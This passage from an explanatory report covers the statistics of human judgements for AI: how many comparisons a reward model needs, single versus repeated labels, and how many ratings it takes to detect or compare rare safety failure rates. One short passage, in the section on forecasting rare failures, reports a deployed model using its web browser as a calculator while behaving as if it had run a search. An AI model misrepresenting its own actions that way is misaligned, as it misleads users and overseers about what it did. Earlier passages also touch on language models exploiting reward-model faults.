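and whichever term is smaller is the one that matters. If $K_{\text{div}}$ is smaller, more comparisons add nothing until the developer lets the language model move further. If $\log M$ is smaller, moving further mostly exploits the reward model's mistakes. The two should therefore rise together, but slowly. Ten times as many comparisons support only 2.3 more of divergence, which corresponds to picking from about ten times as many samples.

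Under this law alone, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 multiplies the improvement by $\sqrt{5/4}$, an increase of about 12%. Going from 100,000 to 1,000,000 would increase it by less than 10%.

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, and sampled 600 responses to each from a small language model. They split these into 300 pairs per prompt, or 300,000 in all. They trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then used each reward model to pick responses to 128 new prompts from up to 8,192 candidates, and recorded the peak true quality of its picks.

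For the smallest reward model and noise-free labels, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, compared with 80% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57% for a straight line in $M$, so returns clearly diminish fast. The exact formula is less certain. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, which is statistically indistinguishable from the result for $\sqrt{\log M}$, and it fit marginally better when the labels were noisy. For the larger reward models, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit better when the labels were noise-free.

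The fitted curves also have a free starting height, so the 12% figure does not apply to them, but their shape is still a usable guide. On a square-root-of-log curve, about 49% of the total rise between 600 and 300,000 comparisons has occurred by 10,000 comparisons, and about 85% by 100,000. On a plain log curve, the figures are 45% and 82%. The two curves differ clearly only outside the tested range. A further hundredfold increase, to 30 million comparisons, would add another 59% of that rise on the square-root-of-log curve and 74% on the plain log curve.

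The "rater" in these experiments was a reward model with 70 billion parameters. It had a single, unchanging set of preferences and made no errors from fatigue or misread instructions. In the noisy runs, 33.6% of labels differed from the noise-free ones, but those errors were simulated with the Bradley–Terry formula, so they fell mostly on close pairs and were otherwise random. Errors from human raters who all prefer longer answers would not be random in this way. Aouad and colleagues only re-weighted or selected among responses that a language model had already written. They leave human preferences and full training of a language model to future work.

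Their numbers may also not apply to human data because of how they increased $M$. They added prompts with 300 comparisons each, so 600 comparisons covered two prompts and 10,000 covered 33. A human dataset of 10,000 comparisons usually covers thousands of prompts, so it may well train a better reward model than the experiment suggests, and the curve may flatten at a different number of comparisons.

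### What a raw count leaves out

Coverage probably explains why reward models work at all with so few comparisons. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that the Bradley–Terry formula was designed to rank players who meet repeatedly. Estimating the scores of $n$ players from random matches takes at least on the order of $n \log n$ comparisons, much as sorting a list does. For 1,000 players, that is roughly 10,000 comparisons. One public leaderboard of 130 language models used more than 1.7 million comparisons, and each model took part in over 26,000 on average. In a typical reward-model dataset, each response appears in only one comparison, so 1,000 responses come with 500 comparisons.

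That is far too few to score each response separately. A reward model can work with so few because it scores the features of a text rather than the text as a whole. If raters prefer a working code sample to a broken one in 200 different pairs, the model can learn to score working code higher, even in samples that nobody has compared. Sun and colleagues prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, the scores from such a model approach the true ones as comparisons accumulate. But the guaranteed rate depends on how many numbers the model uses to represent a text, and with the usual thousands, it is too slow to help in deciding how many comparisons to collect.

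The variety of prompts matters as well as the number of comparisons. Three hundred comparisons on one prompt teach the model less about other prompts than one comparison on each of 300 prompts. The variety of raters matters too. Early in Anthropic's project, about 20 crowd workers produced some 80% of the data, so the reward model was largely learning those workers' preferences.

Labels are also worth more when the two responses differ clearly in quality, because raters make fewer mistakes. In a worked example by Sun and colleagues, raters label 67% of pairs correctly. Doubling the spread in quality raises this to 78%, which makes each label worth two and a half times as much by the $(1-2e)^2$ rule. Sun and colleagues suggest comparing responses to different prompts, which tend to differ more in quality. This should help in theory, but a rater may find it hard to say whether a good poem is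 better than a mediocre tax calculation, and a developer mainly needs to know which of two poems is better. Wider gaps also do not always help in practice. Shen and colleagues trained on pairs with dissimilar wording and found a benefit mostly for a model with 350 million parameters, and little for models with a billion or more.

It also matters which model wrote the responses. A reward model learns to judge the responses in its training data, which may be worse than anything the language model writes after a few months of improvement. Bai and colleagues found that accuracy fell when both responses in a pair had high scores. Good responses were rare in the data, and two good responses are also hard to tell apart. For about five weeks, they retrained the models on new comparisons roughly every week and gave the raters the updated versions. This phase added only 22,000 comparisons to the existing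 140,000, but crowd workers clearly preferred the resulting models. An experiment that held the dataset size fixed also suggested that the newer comparisons helped. For a developer with an old dataset, a small batch of comparisons between the current model's responses is probably a better purchase than a large batch of the old kind.

Public comparisons cost almost nothing to download, but adding more of them may not improve a reward model unless they are curated first. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources. In a test on an early version of the dataset, which had 16 million pairs, they added 12 million uncurated pairs to the training data, and the resulting reward model did no better than the one they started with. When they filtered the pairs and corrected some of the labels, performance kept rising as the data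 grew. About 290,000 curated pairs were enough for a model with 8 billion parameters to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion.

People checked only a small part of this data, and language models guided by their verdicts did the rest. The human part mattered most. Filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. How the people worked made a large difference as well:

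| What the checkers had | Gain over the starting model |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two responses | 0.4 points |
| The same, plus notes on the task and what a good answer needs | 1.1 points |
| The same, plus search engines, other tools and a full protocol | 3.2 points |

Each group of labels came from a different subset of the data, and Liu and colleagues had already found that the subsets differed by up to 0.6 points. The first gain could therefore be due to chance, though the last probably isn't. The result suggests that half an hour spent on instructions and tools may help more than many quick judgments. It doesn't show that additional human labels are useless, because the uncurated pool mixed public data of very uneven quality, much of it labelled by machines.

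### New pairs or repeated labels

A developer who can collect 30,000 judgements could label 30,000 pairs once each, or label 10,000 pairs three times each and keep the majority verdict. The first dataset has noisier labels but three times as many prompts, and it is usually better for training.

In the simple error model, with each rater wrong 16% of the time, the majority of three is wrong when at least two are wrong. This happens with probability $3e^2 - 2e^3$, or 6.9%. By the $(1-2e)^2$ rule, a single label carries 46% of the information in a perfect one, and a majority label carries 74%.

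| | Pairs | Information per pair | Equivalent perfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label each | 30,000 | 0.46 | 13,900 |
| Majority of three | 10,000 | 0.74 | 7,400 |

Single labels come out almost twice as good as majority votes of three. The advantage falls to 1.6 times when raters have a 25% error rate, and stays above 1.3 times even when they are barely better than chance. Training on all three verdicts instead of the majority does a little better, but still gains nothing over labeling new pairs. With single labels, the reward model averages out the noise across many pairs that share a feature, just as Aouad and colleagues' design averages it out across 140 opponents.

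The calculation assumes that a new pair costs nothing to produce. That is nearly true when prompts come from a log of user requests and a language model writes both responses, but not when a doctor has to write each prompt. With a 16% error rate, taking the majority of three judgements per pair becomes the better use of the budget once producing a pair costs more than about 2.3 times as much as one judgement.

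The evidence from practice is mostly indirect, but it tends to support the same conclusion. OpenAI mostly collected one label per comparison and Anthropic checked its labels only lightly, yet both produced useful reward models. In the noisy runs by Aouad and colleagues, each pair had a single label that was wrong a third of the time, and improvement still followed roughly the same curve. Strong reward models have also been trained on NVIDIA's small datasets, which have several raters per item, but NVIDIA also used specialist raters and heavy filtering, so it is hard to tell how much the repeated ratings contributed.

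A few situations do call for repeated labels. In the held-out test set, they make the labels cleaner, which raises the highest accuracy the reward model can score and makes the learning curve easier to read. Projects that need to know how people split on a question also need several labels per item, because one label can't show disagreement.

### Deciding whether to buy more

The following procedure uses data that a developer already has to estimate the value of the next batch.

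1. **Hold back a test set.** Split by prompt or conversation, so that no prompt appears in both training and test data. Five thousand comparisons measure an accuracy of 70% to within about 1.3 points either way. Differences between two models on the same test set are usually more precise than that.
2. **Train on nested subsets.** Use, say, an eighth, a quarter, half and all of the training data, with each subset contained in the next. Draw them at random by prompt and keep every other setting the same. Train two or three times at each size with different random draws, because the luck of one run can easily be worth half a point.
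3. **Fit the curve.** Plot accuracy against the number of doublings and fit a straight line.
4. **Price the next point.** If the slope is $b$ points per doubling and the developer has $D$ comparisons, one more point takes $D\,(2^{1/b}-1)$ more.
5. **Check that the gain matters.** Let the reward model trained on half the data and the one trained on all of it each pick the best of, say, 16 responses to new prompts. Then ask raters to compare the picks. If they can't tell the difference, the last doubling bought nothing that users would notice.

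Suppose the four subsets give these results:

| Training comparisons | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 2,500 | 64.1% |
| 5,000 | 65.8% |
| 10,000 | 67.2% |
| 20,000 | 68.9% |

The best-fitting line rises by 1.6 points per doubling. The next point would take about 11,000 more comparisons and the one after it 17,000. Gaining three points would take about 55,000, nearly three times the existing dataset. For plausible slopes between 1.3 and 1.8, the next point would take between 9,400 and 14,000. These figures count only usable comparisons. If cleaning removes 29% of the comparisons collected, as it did for *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the developer has to buy about 15,500 to end up with 11,000. The developer can then multiply the number to buy by the price of a judgement and compare the total with other uses of the money, such as a larger reward model, better instructions or fresh responses.

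Stopping makes sense when the next point costs more than one of those alternatives would, or when raters see no difference in step 5. A flat curve alone is a weaker reason to stop, because noisy test labels can flatten it. Having several raters relabel each of a few hundred test items will show whether the model or the labels are causing the plateau.

A rising curve can be just as misleading. It measures how well the reward model predicts these raters' choices on these kinds of prompts, so it also rises when the model gets better at predicting a preference for dead links. Shen and colleagues found that more data raised accuracy on test comparisons from the same source, while scores on RewardBench, a broader benchmark, often stayed flat and sometimes fell. On RewardBench's safety section, models trained on SafeRLHF scored highest at every dataset size, and training on 10,000 SafeRLHF comparisons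 gave better results than training on 140,000 of Anthropic's. A developer should therefore plot a second curve using prompts from the intended use. A public benchmark is a poor substitute because, as Liu and colleagues found, improvements on RewardBench from about 80% to above 90% did not reliably carry over to seven newer tests.

Taking subsets in order of collection can make the curve overstate the value of more data. Raters improve with practice and instructions get clearer, so some of the gain may come from better data rather than more of it. Random subsets avoid this problem, but they only predict the value of adding data with the same mixture.

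Extrapolation is safest over one doubling and quickly becomes less reliable beyond that. Accuracy plotted against the logarithm of the number of comparisons can't follow a straight line forever, since it can't pass 100%, and four measurements with half a percentage point of noise on each are not enough to locate the bend. The language model also changes once training begins. Bai and colleagues tested for this by splitting their comparisons in half and training a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a language model against one reward model and scored its responses with both. The two sets of scores rose together at first, then separated as the language model began to exploit faults in the reward model used to train it. This test needs no new labels. If the scores separate early, the accuracy curve overstates how much the reward model can safely be used for, and the next comparisons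 should come from responses on which the two reward models disagree.

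## How many judgements it takes to detect a failure rate

A reward model can learn from noisy labels because the noise averages out over thousands of pairs, but a safety test of a well-behaved system has few failures to count. If 1% of responses break a rule, raters need to check about 300 to be fairly sure of finding one failure. Measuring the rate to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 responses, and distinguishing it from a 2% rate in another system takes about 2,300 from each. Rater mistakes and reused prompts increase all these numbers.

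### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a system breaks a rule in a share $p$ of its responses, and raters who never make mistakes check $N$ independent responses. Each response is acceptable with probability $1-p$, so all of them are acceptable with probability $(1-p)^N$. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the developer needs that probability to be 5% or less:

$$(1-p)^N \le 0.05 \quad\text{so}\quad N \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

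For a failure rate of 1%, the formula gives −2.996 divided by −0.01005, or 298.1, which rounds up to 299 responses.

| True failure rate | 80% chance of seeing a failure | 95% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16 | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 161 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 1,609 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 16,094 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

A failure that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many responses to find. Raising the chance of finding it from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more responses.

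When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$, and $\ln 0.05 \approx -3$, so the formula reduces to $N \approx 3/p$, which statisticians call the rule of three. The sample has to be large enough that the developer expects three failures, because a count that averages three is still zero about 5% of the time.

The rule also works backwards. If raters find no failures in $N$ responses, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about $3/N$, or exactly $1-0.05^{1/N}$. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this to AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. A system that handles all 520 safely has an upper limit of 0.57%, or one failure in 174. Kaur argues that developers should publish this limit instead of writing that they observed no harmful outputs. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for testing automated evaluators, does so for its own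 result: it reports zero false alarms in 20 cases as a rate of up to 13.9%. (These limits are one-sided. A two-sided 95% interval has an upper limit of about $3.7/N$, so a report should state which kind it uses.)

A system with a failure rate of 1% or more would produce 299 responses without a failure at most 5% of the time. Such a clean result doesn't mean the rate has a 95% chance of being below 1%, because that chance also depends on what the developer had reason to believe before the test. A clean result may also do little to distinguish between two low rates. In Kaur's calculations, 520 clean responses favour a rate of 0.5% over 1% by about 14 to 1, but favour 0.05% over 0.1% by only 1.3 to 1.

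### Estimating the rate

Once raters have found some failures, the developer can also calculate a lower limit. The exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval is calculated directly from the binomial distribution. If raters find $k$ failures, the upper limit is the failure rate at which $k$ or fewer failures would occur 2.5% of the time. The lower limit is the rate at which $k$ or more would occur 2.5% of the time.

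In *PresenceBench* (2026), a test of how language models adapt to a user's state, people rated 360 safety cases and found 13 failures, a rate of 3.61%. The exact interval is 1.94% to 6.10%. The usual formula, plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, gives 1.68% to 5.54%, which is too low at both ends. For one of the models, Claude, raters found 3 failures in 90 cases. The exact interval is 0.69% to 9.43%, while the usual formula gives an impossible lower limit of −0.4% and an upper limit of 7.0%.

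The usual formula fails because it assumes a symmetrical bell curve, while the count of a rare event is lopsided. It also calculates the margin of error from the observed count, so an unluckily low count makes the estimate too low and the interval too narrow. For example, if the true rate is 1% and raters check 300 responses, they will find at most one failure about 20% of the time, and the whole interval will then lie below 1%. The 95% interval therefore contains the true rate only about 80% of the time, and nearly all of its misses make the system look safer than it is.

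The exact interval always provides at least its stated confidence, but it is often wider than necessary, so Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. Some excess width may be acceptable for a safety claim. None of these intervals can make up for missing data. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the exact lower limit stays at zero until raters see a failure, so a test with no observed failures cannot show that a system ever fails.

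Precision depends mainly on how many failures the raters find. To estimate a small rate to within a fraction $h$ of itself, a developer needs about $3.84/h^2$ failures:

- About 15 failures give the rate to within half its value. At a true rate of 1%, that takes about 1,500 responses, and the exact interval for 15 failures in 1,500 runs from 0.6% to 1.6%.
- About 96 failures give the rate to within a fifth of its value, which takes roughly 9,500 responses at 1% and 96,000 at 0.1%.

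### Comparing two systems

A comparison needs more responses because both observed rates are uncertain. For failure rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number needed from each system is approximately

$$N = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the systems are equally safe, and the 0.84 gives 80% power. For rates of 1% and 2%, the square is 7.85, the bracket is 0.0099 + 0.0196 = 0.0295, and the denominator is 0.0001. The result is about 2,300 responses from each system, or 4,600 in total. Telling 1% from 0.5% takes 4,670 from each, as Kaur also calculates. Telling 5% from 3%, the earlier example in which 200 responses from each system gave 17% power, takes about 1,500 from each.

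| Lower failure rate | Estimate it to within half its value | Tell it from a rate twice as high |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,500 | 2,300 from each system |
| 0.1% | 15,400 | 23,500 from each system |
| 0.01% | 154,000 | 235,000 from each system |

Giving both systems the same prompts can reduce these numbers, but only if the systems tend to fail on the same prompts. In the best case, the less safe system fails on every prompt that the safer one fails on, and about 800 prompts are enough to distinguish a 1% failure rate from a 2% rate. If the failures are unrelated, the developer still needs 2,300 prompts.

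PresenceBench shows that a small comparison can be inconclusive even when one group fails six times as often as the other. Models given one set of instructions failed in 6 of 72 cases, and unmodified models failed in 1 of 72. The difference is not statistically significant, and its interval runs from 0.6 percentage points in favour of the instructions to 15.7 points against them. If these were the true failure rates, a test with 80% power would need about 150 cases in each group.

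### When raters make mistakes

So far we have assumed that raters make no mistakes. Real raters do, and we describe their accuracy with two rates: sensitivity (the share of real failures they flag) and specificity (the share of acceptable responses they pass).

Failures look rarer than they are when raters miss some of them. If raters flag 80% of real failures (a sensitivity of 80%), a true failure rate of 0.1% produces correct flags in only 0.08% of responses. The zero-failure rule then requires 3,744 responses instead of 2,995. The developer also has to estimate the sensitivity, usually by mixing known failures into the responses being rated. If raters catch 40 out of 50, the exact interval for their sensitivity runs from 66% to 90%, and planning for 66% raises the requirement to about 4,500 responses. Sensitivity measured on a batch full of failures may also be too high, since raters tend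 to miss more when failures are rare.

Imperfect specificity causes a different problem. Take 100,000 responses with a failure rate of 0.1%, and raters with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Acceptable responses | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| **Total** | 1,079 | 98,921 | 100,000 |

Only 80 of the 1,079 flags, or about 7%, are real failures. The flagged share is 1.08%, nearly eleven times the true rate. OpenAI describes the same problem with its detection system for mental-health conversations, and compares it to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

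#### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If the developer knows the sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp), simple algebra recovers the true rate. The flagged share $f$ consists of real failures that raters caught and acceptable responses that they flagged by mistake:

$$f = \text{Se}\cdot p + (1-\text{Sp})(1-p)$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this for $p$ to obtain a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978:

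$$p = \frac{f+\text{Sp}-1}{\text{Se}+\text{Sp}-1}$$

In the table, that gives (0.01079 + 0.99 − 1)/0.79, which is 0.1%, as it should be.

The correction adds uncertainty. Dividing by $\text{Se}+\text{Sp}-1$ magnifies random variation in the flagged share, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result becomes unstable when this divisor is small. The developer must also estimate Se and Sp from check items with known answers. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, combine all the sources of error in one formula. They wrote it for language models acting as judges, but it applies equally to people. With $C_0$ acceptable check items and $C_1$ known failures, the standard error is

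$$\frac{1}{\text{Se}+\text{Sp}-1}\sqrt{\frac{f(1-f)}{N}+(1-p)^2\,\frac{\text{Sp}(1-\text{Sp})}{C_0}+p^2\,\frac{\text{Se}(1-\text{Se})}{C_1}}$$

The correction works reasonably well for common failures. Suppose raters flag 120 of 1,000 responses, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%. The corrected failure rate is 12.8%. The margin of error is 2.0 percentage points on the raw flagged share. After the correction, it is 2.6 points if the raters' accuracy is known exactly, and 3.5 points if the developer estimated it from 200 check items of each kind. More test responses would reduce only the sampling error in the flagged share, so beyond some point the developer should collect more check items instead.

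The correction is nearly useless for rare failures. With 3,744 responses and a true failure rate of 0.1%, the margin of error is 0.4 points even if the developer knows the raters' accuracy exactly. A small error in the specificity estimate is just as damaging, because if the developer believes specificity is 98.9% when it is really 99%, the corrected failure rate in the example becomes negative. Measuring a specificity of 99% to within 0.1 points takes about 38,000 acceptable check items, about ten times the number of responses in the test.

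Typical calibration sets are much smaller. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments in scientific peer reviews were similar, and checked its specificity on 94 dissimilar pairs. GPT-5.4 classified 91 correctly, so the exact interval for its false-alarm rate is about 0.7% to 9%. That was adequate for the paper's purpose, and the paper carried the uncertainty through to its final intervals, but the uncertainty would be far too large for detecting a failure rate of 0.1%.

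#### Checking every flag

When failures are rare, it is better to have more careful or more expert raters adjudicate every flagged response. In the test with 3,744 responses, raters would flag about 40, of which about 3 would be real failures. Reviewing those 40 adds about 1% to the number of judgements, and three experts could discuss each one without greatly increasing the total.

If the experts confirm 3 failures, dividing 3 by 3,744 and by the sensitivity of 80% gives an estimated rate of 0.10%, with an interval from 0.02% to 0.29%. The Rogan–Gladen interval for the same test runs from below zero to about 0.5%. Adjudication can't recover failures that the first raters missed, so the developer still needs known failures among the check items to estimate sensitivity. Mixing a few unflagged responses into the experts' batch also helps, because experts who know that every item was flagged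 may be too ready to confirm the flags.

### Several responses to one prompt

The calculations above assume independent responses, but a prompt that trips a system once is likely to trip it again. For $m$ responses to each prompt, the design effect is

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the verdicts on two responses to the same prompt. It is 0 if the prompt makes no difference and 1 if all responses to a prompt succeed or fail together. Dividing the number of responses by the design effect gives the number of independent responses that would be equally informative.

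For example, 300 prompts with 10 responses each produce 3,000 responses. If $\rho$ is 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, and the 3,000 responses give as much information as about 1,580 independent ones. If $\rho$ is 0.5, they are equivalent to about 550. If $\rho$ is 1, they are equivalent to 300, and nine-tenths of the judgements add no information.

The design effect describes the width of an interval, so using it in the zero-failure rule is only an approximation. Kaur suggests a model in which every prompt has its own failure probability. Under one common version of that model, with 10 responses per prompt and a $\rho$ of 0.1, it takes about 4,300 responses to detect a rate of 0.1%. Multiplying 2,995 by the design effect gives 5,700, which is too cautious here.

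A developer who wants the overall failure rate should therefore spread the budget over as many prompts as possible. Repeated responses help determine whether a particular prompt is safe. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) generated 20 responses to each prompt from a small Llama model and found that a single response matched the majority verdict only 92.5% of the time. It recommends at least three responses per prompt. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found little further gain in precision beyond 20 to 50.

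Published results often don't make clear whether a failure rate is per prompt or per response. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which counts 4 harmful cases among 328 prompts. The exact confidence interval for the share of prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic generated five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. If one harmful response was enough to count a prompt, there could be anywhere from 4 to 20 harmful responses, a rate of 0.2% to 1.2% per response.

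The same issue arises when experts try to break a system through conversation, adjusting each attempt based on the last. Kaur argues that a hundred such attempts by one expert count as a single trial. To get a second trial, another person has to start from scratch.

### Stopping early

Raters usually deliver their judgements in batches, so a developer may want to stop as soon as the answer seems clear. In a zero-failure test, the developer can always stop at the first confirmed failure, because the system can no longer pass. A pass still requires all 299 responses, or whatever number the developer chose in advance.

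However, a test's stopping point is a poor basis for estimating the failure rate. If a system fails 1% of the time and the developer always stops at the first failure, dividing one by the number of responses checked gives an average estimate of 4.7%. Runs in which the first failure comes early by chance inflate the average.

Stopping early is riskier when comparing two systems. Suppose the systems are equally safe, and a developer tests for a difference at the usual 5% level after each fifth of the data, stopping if the result is significant. Each test can produce a false alarm by chance, so the overall probability of one rises from 5% to about 14%. With ten tests, it is about 19%.

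In 1977, Stuart Pocock published a correction for clinical trials that sets a stricter threshold at every look. For five looks, the threshold is about 1.6% instead of 5%. The maximum sample is about 23% larger for 80% power, so telling a 1% failure rate from a 2% one could take up to 2,850 responses from each system. But the test often ends early when the difference is large.

A developer who wants to check the result after every response can keep a running score instead. To test whether the failure rate is as high as 1%, the developer starts the score at 1 and multiplies it by 0.999/0.99 for each acceptable response and by 0.1 for each failure. Each multiplier is the probability of that verdict at a failure rate of 0.1%, divided by its probability at 1%. If the true rate is 1% or more, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the developer checks. With no failures,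 the score reaches 20 after 332 responses, only 33 more than the fixed test. A failure doesn't end the test, but each one adds about 255 responses.

Some other methods that allow continual checking of the results need more judgements than necessary when failures are rare. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a general-purpose bound whose width doesn't depend on the observed failure rate. By its formula, ruling out a failure rate of 1% would take about 32,000 responses with no failures.

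Bayesian methods offer another approach. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) recommends stopping when the estimate is precise enough for its purpose, and points out that Bayesian conclusions don't depend on the reason for stopping. However, the developer's starting assumptions affect those conclusions, and matter a great deal when the data contain only two or three failures. The items must also be in random order, because if the easy prompts come first, any method will stop too soon and underestimate the failure rate.

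Retesting is a less obvious form of repeated looking. If a developer tests ten versions of a system that each fail 1% of the time, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes a 299-response test.

### Which prompts the rate describes

As with Sparrow's 8%, a failure rate measured on one set of prompts places no limit on the rate for another. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar set, HarmBench, with 9,089 real questions that people had asked chatbots. By one measure of word use, the harmful requests were about three times as similar to each other as to the real questions. This confirms that the two sets don't represent ordinary use. They may still resemble what attackers write, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

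To estimate the failure rate on ordinary traffic, a developer should draw prompts at random from real use, and the sample will usually have to be large. Under deliberate attack, the rate depends as much on the attacker's skill and persistence as on the system, but a skilled attack can be much more informative than a large set of fixed prompts. Kaur illustrates this with invented figures, in which a team of attackers would succeed against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. If the team fails, the odds that the system is safe rise by a factor of nine. Getting the same evidence from fixed prompts would take about 4,400 responses without a failure, if an unsafe system failed on 0.1% of prompts and a safe one on 0.05%. A developer would have to measure the attackers' real success rates by testing them against systems already known to be safe or unsafe, and Kaur notes that laboratories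 almost never report such measurements.

### How large human-rated safety tests are

Recent safety tests that report human ratings tend to include a few hundred items. PresenceBench had 360, and clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations about suicide risk for Bentley and colleagues. Even if the raters were perfect and found no failures, those tests could only have ruled out failure rates above 0.8% and 3.3%, respectively.

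OpenAI's clinicians judged 677 responses about severe mental-health symptoms such as psychosis, 630 about self-harm and 507 about emotional reliance on AI. They agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. The 39% reduction in failures from GPT-4o to GPT-5 was in the group of 677, but OpenAI didn't publish the number of failures or say how many responses came from each model. Without those numbers, readers can't tell whether the reduction is statistically significant. If each model wrote half of the 677, a fall in the failure rate from 20% to 12% would be significant, but a fall from 5% to 3% would not, although both are reductions of about 39%.

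In a preliminary review of nine public safety documents on leading models, Kaur found only one result reported with exact numbers of both failures and trials. None of the documents gave the information needed to calculate a design effect. Kaur also examined eight public test sets with between 250 and 2,100 prompts. All but the smallest are large enough to detect a failure rate of 1% with 95% probability, but none is large enough to detect a rate of 0.1% with the same probability.

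### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A system that answers a billion requests a day and fails on one in 100,000 produces 10,000 failures a day. A random sample needs about 300,000 judgements to have a 95% chance of including at least one failure, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate rare failures from smaller samples.

One method makes failures more common and then corrects for the increase. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, altered a language model's internal activity so that it wrote harmful responses more often. They sampled responses from the altered model and weighted each one by how likely the original model was to write it, compared with the altered one. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely to write a particular harmful response, that response counts as one-thousandth of a failure.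 This technique, called importance sampling, matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. It could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 responses.

The method estimates the risk from one prompt at a time, and that risk depends heavily on the prompt's wording. Angell and colleagues rephrased 309 harmful requests without trying to trick the models, and the probability of a harmful response often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the estimate for Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19%. The method also requires access to the model's internal parameters. A language model judged the responses, so the results include its errors.

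*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates from one set of prompts to a much larger one. The researchers estimate the probability of a bad response for each of 100 to 1,000 prompts, including prompts that have never produced one. They convert these probabilities to a scale on which the highest values tend to fall on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of their rarity. They then fit a line to the top ten values and extend it to predict the probability of a bad response from the riskiest prompt among, say, 90,000.

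In tests with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method was too low 72% of the time. Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate without anyone reading a response. Estimating the probabilities from human verdicts would take 100,000 judgements for even 100 responses to each of 1,000 prompts.

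Jones and colleagues assumed that the test prompts and the later prompts came from the same source. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that this isn't enough to make the forecast accurate. They applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. A small sample may miss a rare but dangerous kind of prompt, in which case the line describes only the other kinds. They propose training models to make their worst failures easier to forecast. This reduced the error in their experiments, but it requires changing the system under test.

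OpenAI has tried replaying ordinary traffic on a large scale. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased model write the next response, and used another model to count 20 kinds of failure. After release, they measured the same failures in real use. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases, far more than any human rating budget would cover.

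The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. When a failure's rate changed by at least half, they predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4 they were no better overall than assuming that each failure would stay as common as in the previous model. The largest error was for a failure in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, which better engineering could reduce.

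The lower of those two rates would also require a much larger human test. At 35.2 per 100,000, raters who made no mistakes would need to check about 8,500 responses to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. At the forecast rate, they would need to check about 176,000. Even a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million.

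## More items or more raters per item

A developer who can collect 1,000 judgements could have 1,000 responses judged once each, or 50 responses judged 20 times each. Judging more responses is usually better for measuring an average, such as a failure rate, but judging each response more often can be better for learning how raters' opinions on it divide. The developer also has to decide how many people to hire, which can matter more than how many of them judge each response.

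### Three sources of variation

Suppose raters score responses for safety from 0 to 100, and the developer wants a system's average score. Other responses or other raters would give a different average, and even the same raters wouldn't repeat every score. If each rater does an equal share of the work, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{N}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rater}}}{R}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}{NK}$$

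Here $\sigma^2_{\text{item}}$ measures how much the responses differ in safety, and $\sigma^2_{\text{rater}}$ measures how much the raters differ in overall harshness. The residual covers everything else, such as accidental errors or a usually lenient rater being strict about medical advice. $R$ is the number of distinct raters. The standard error is the square root of the total.

With $NK$ fixed, the last term is constant. Raising $K$ means rating fewer items, so the first term grows. The middle term depends only on $R$, so $K$ affects it only when the same panel judges every item, since $R$ then equals $K$.

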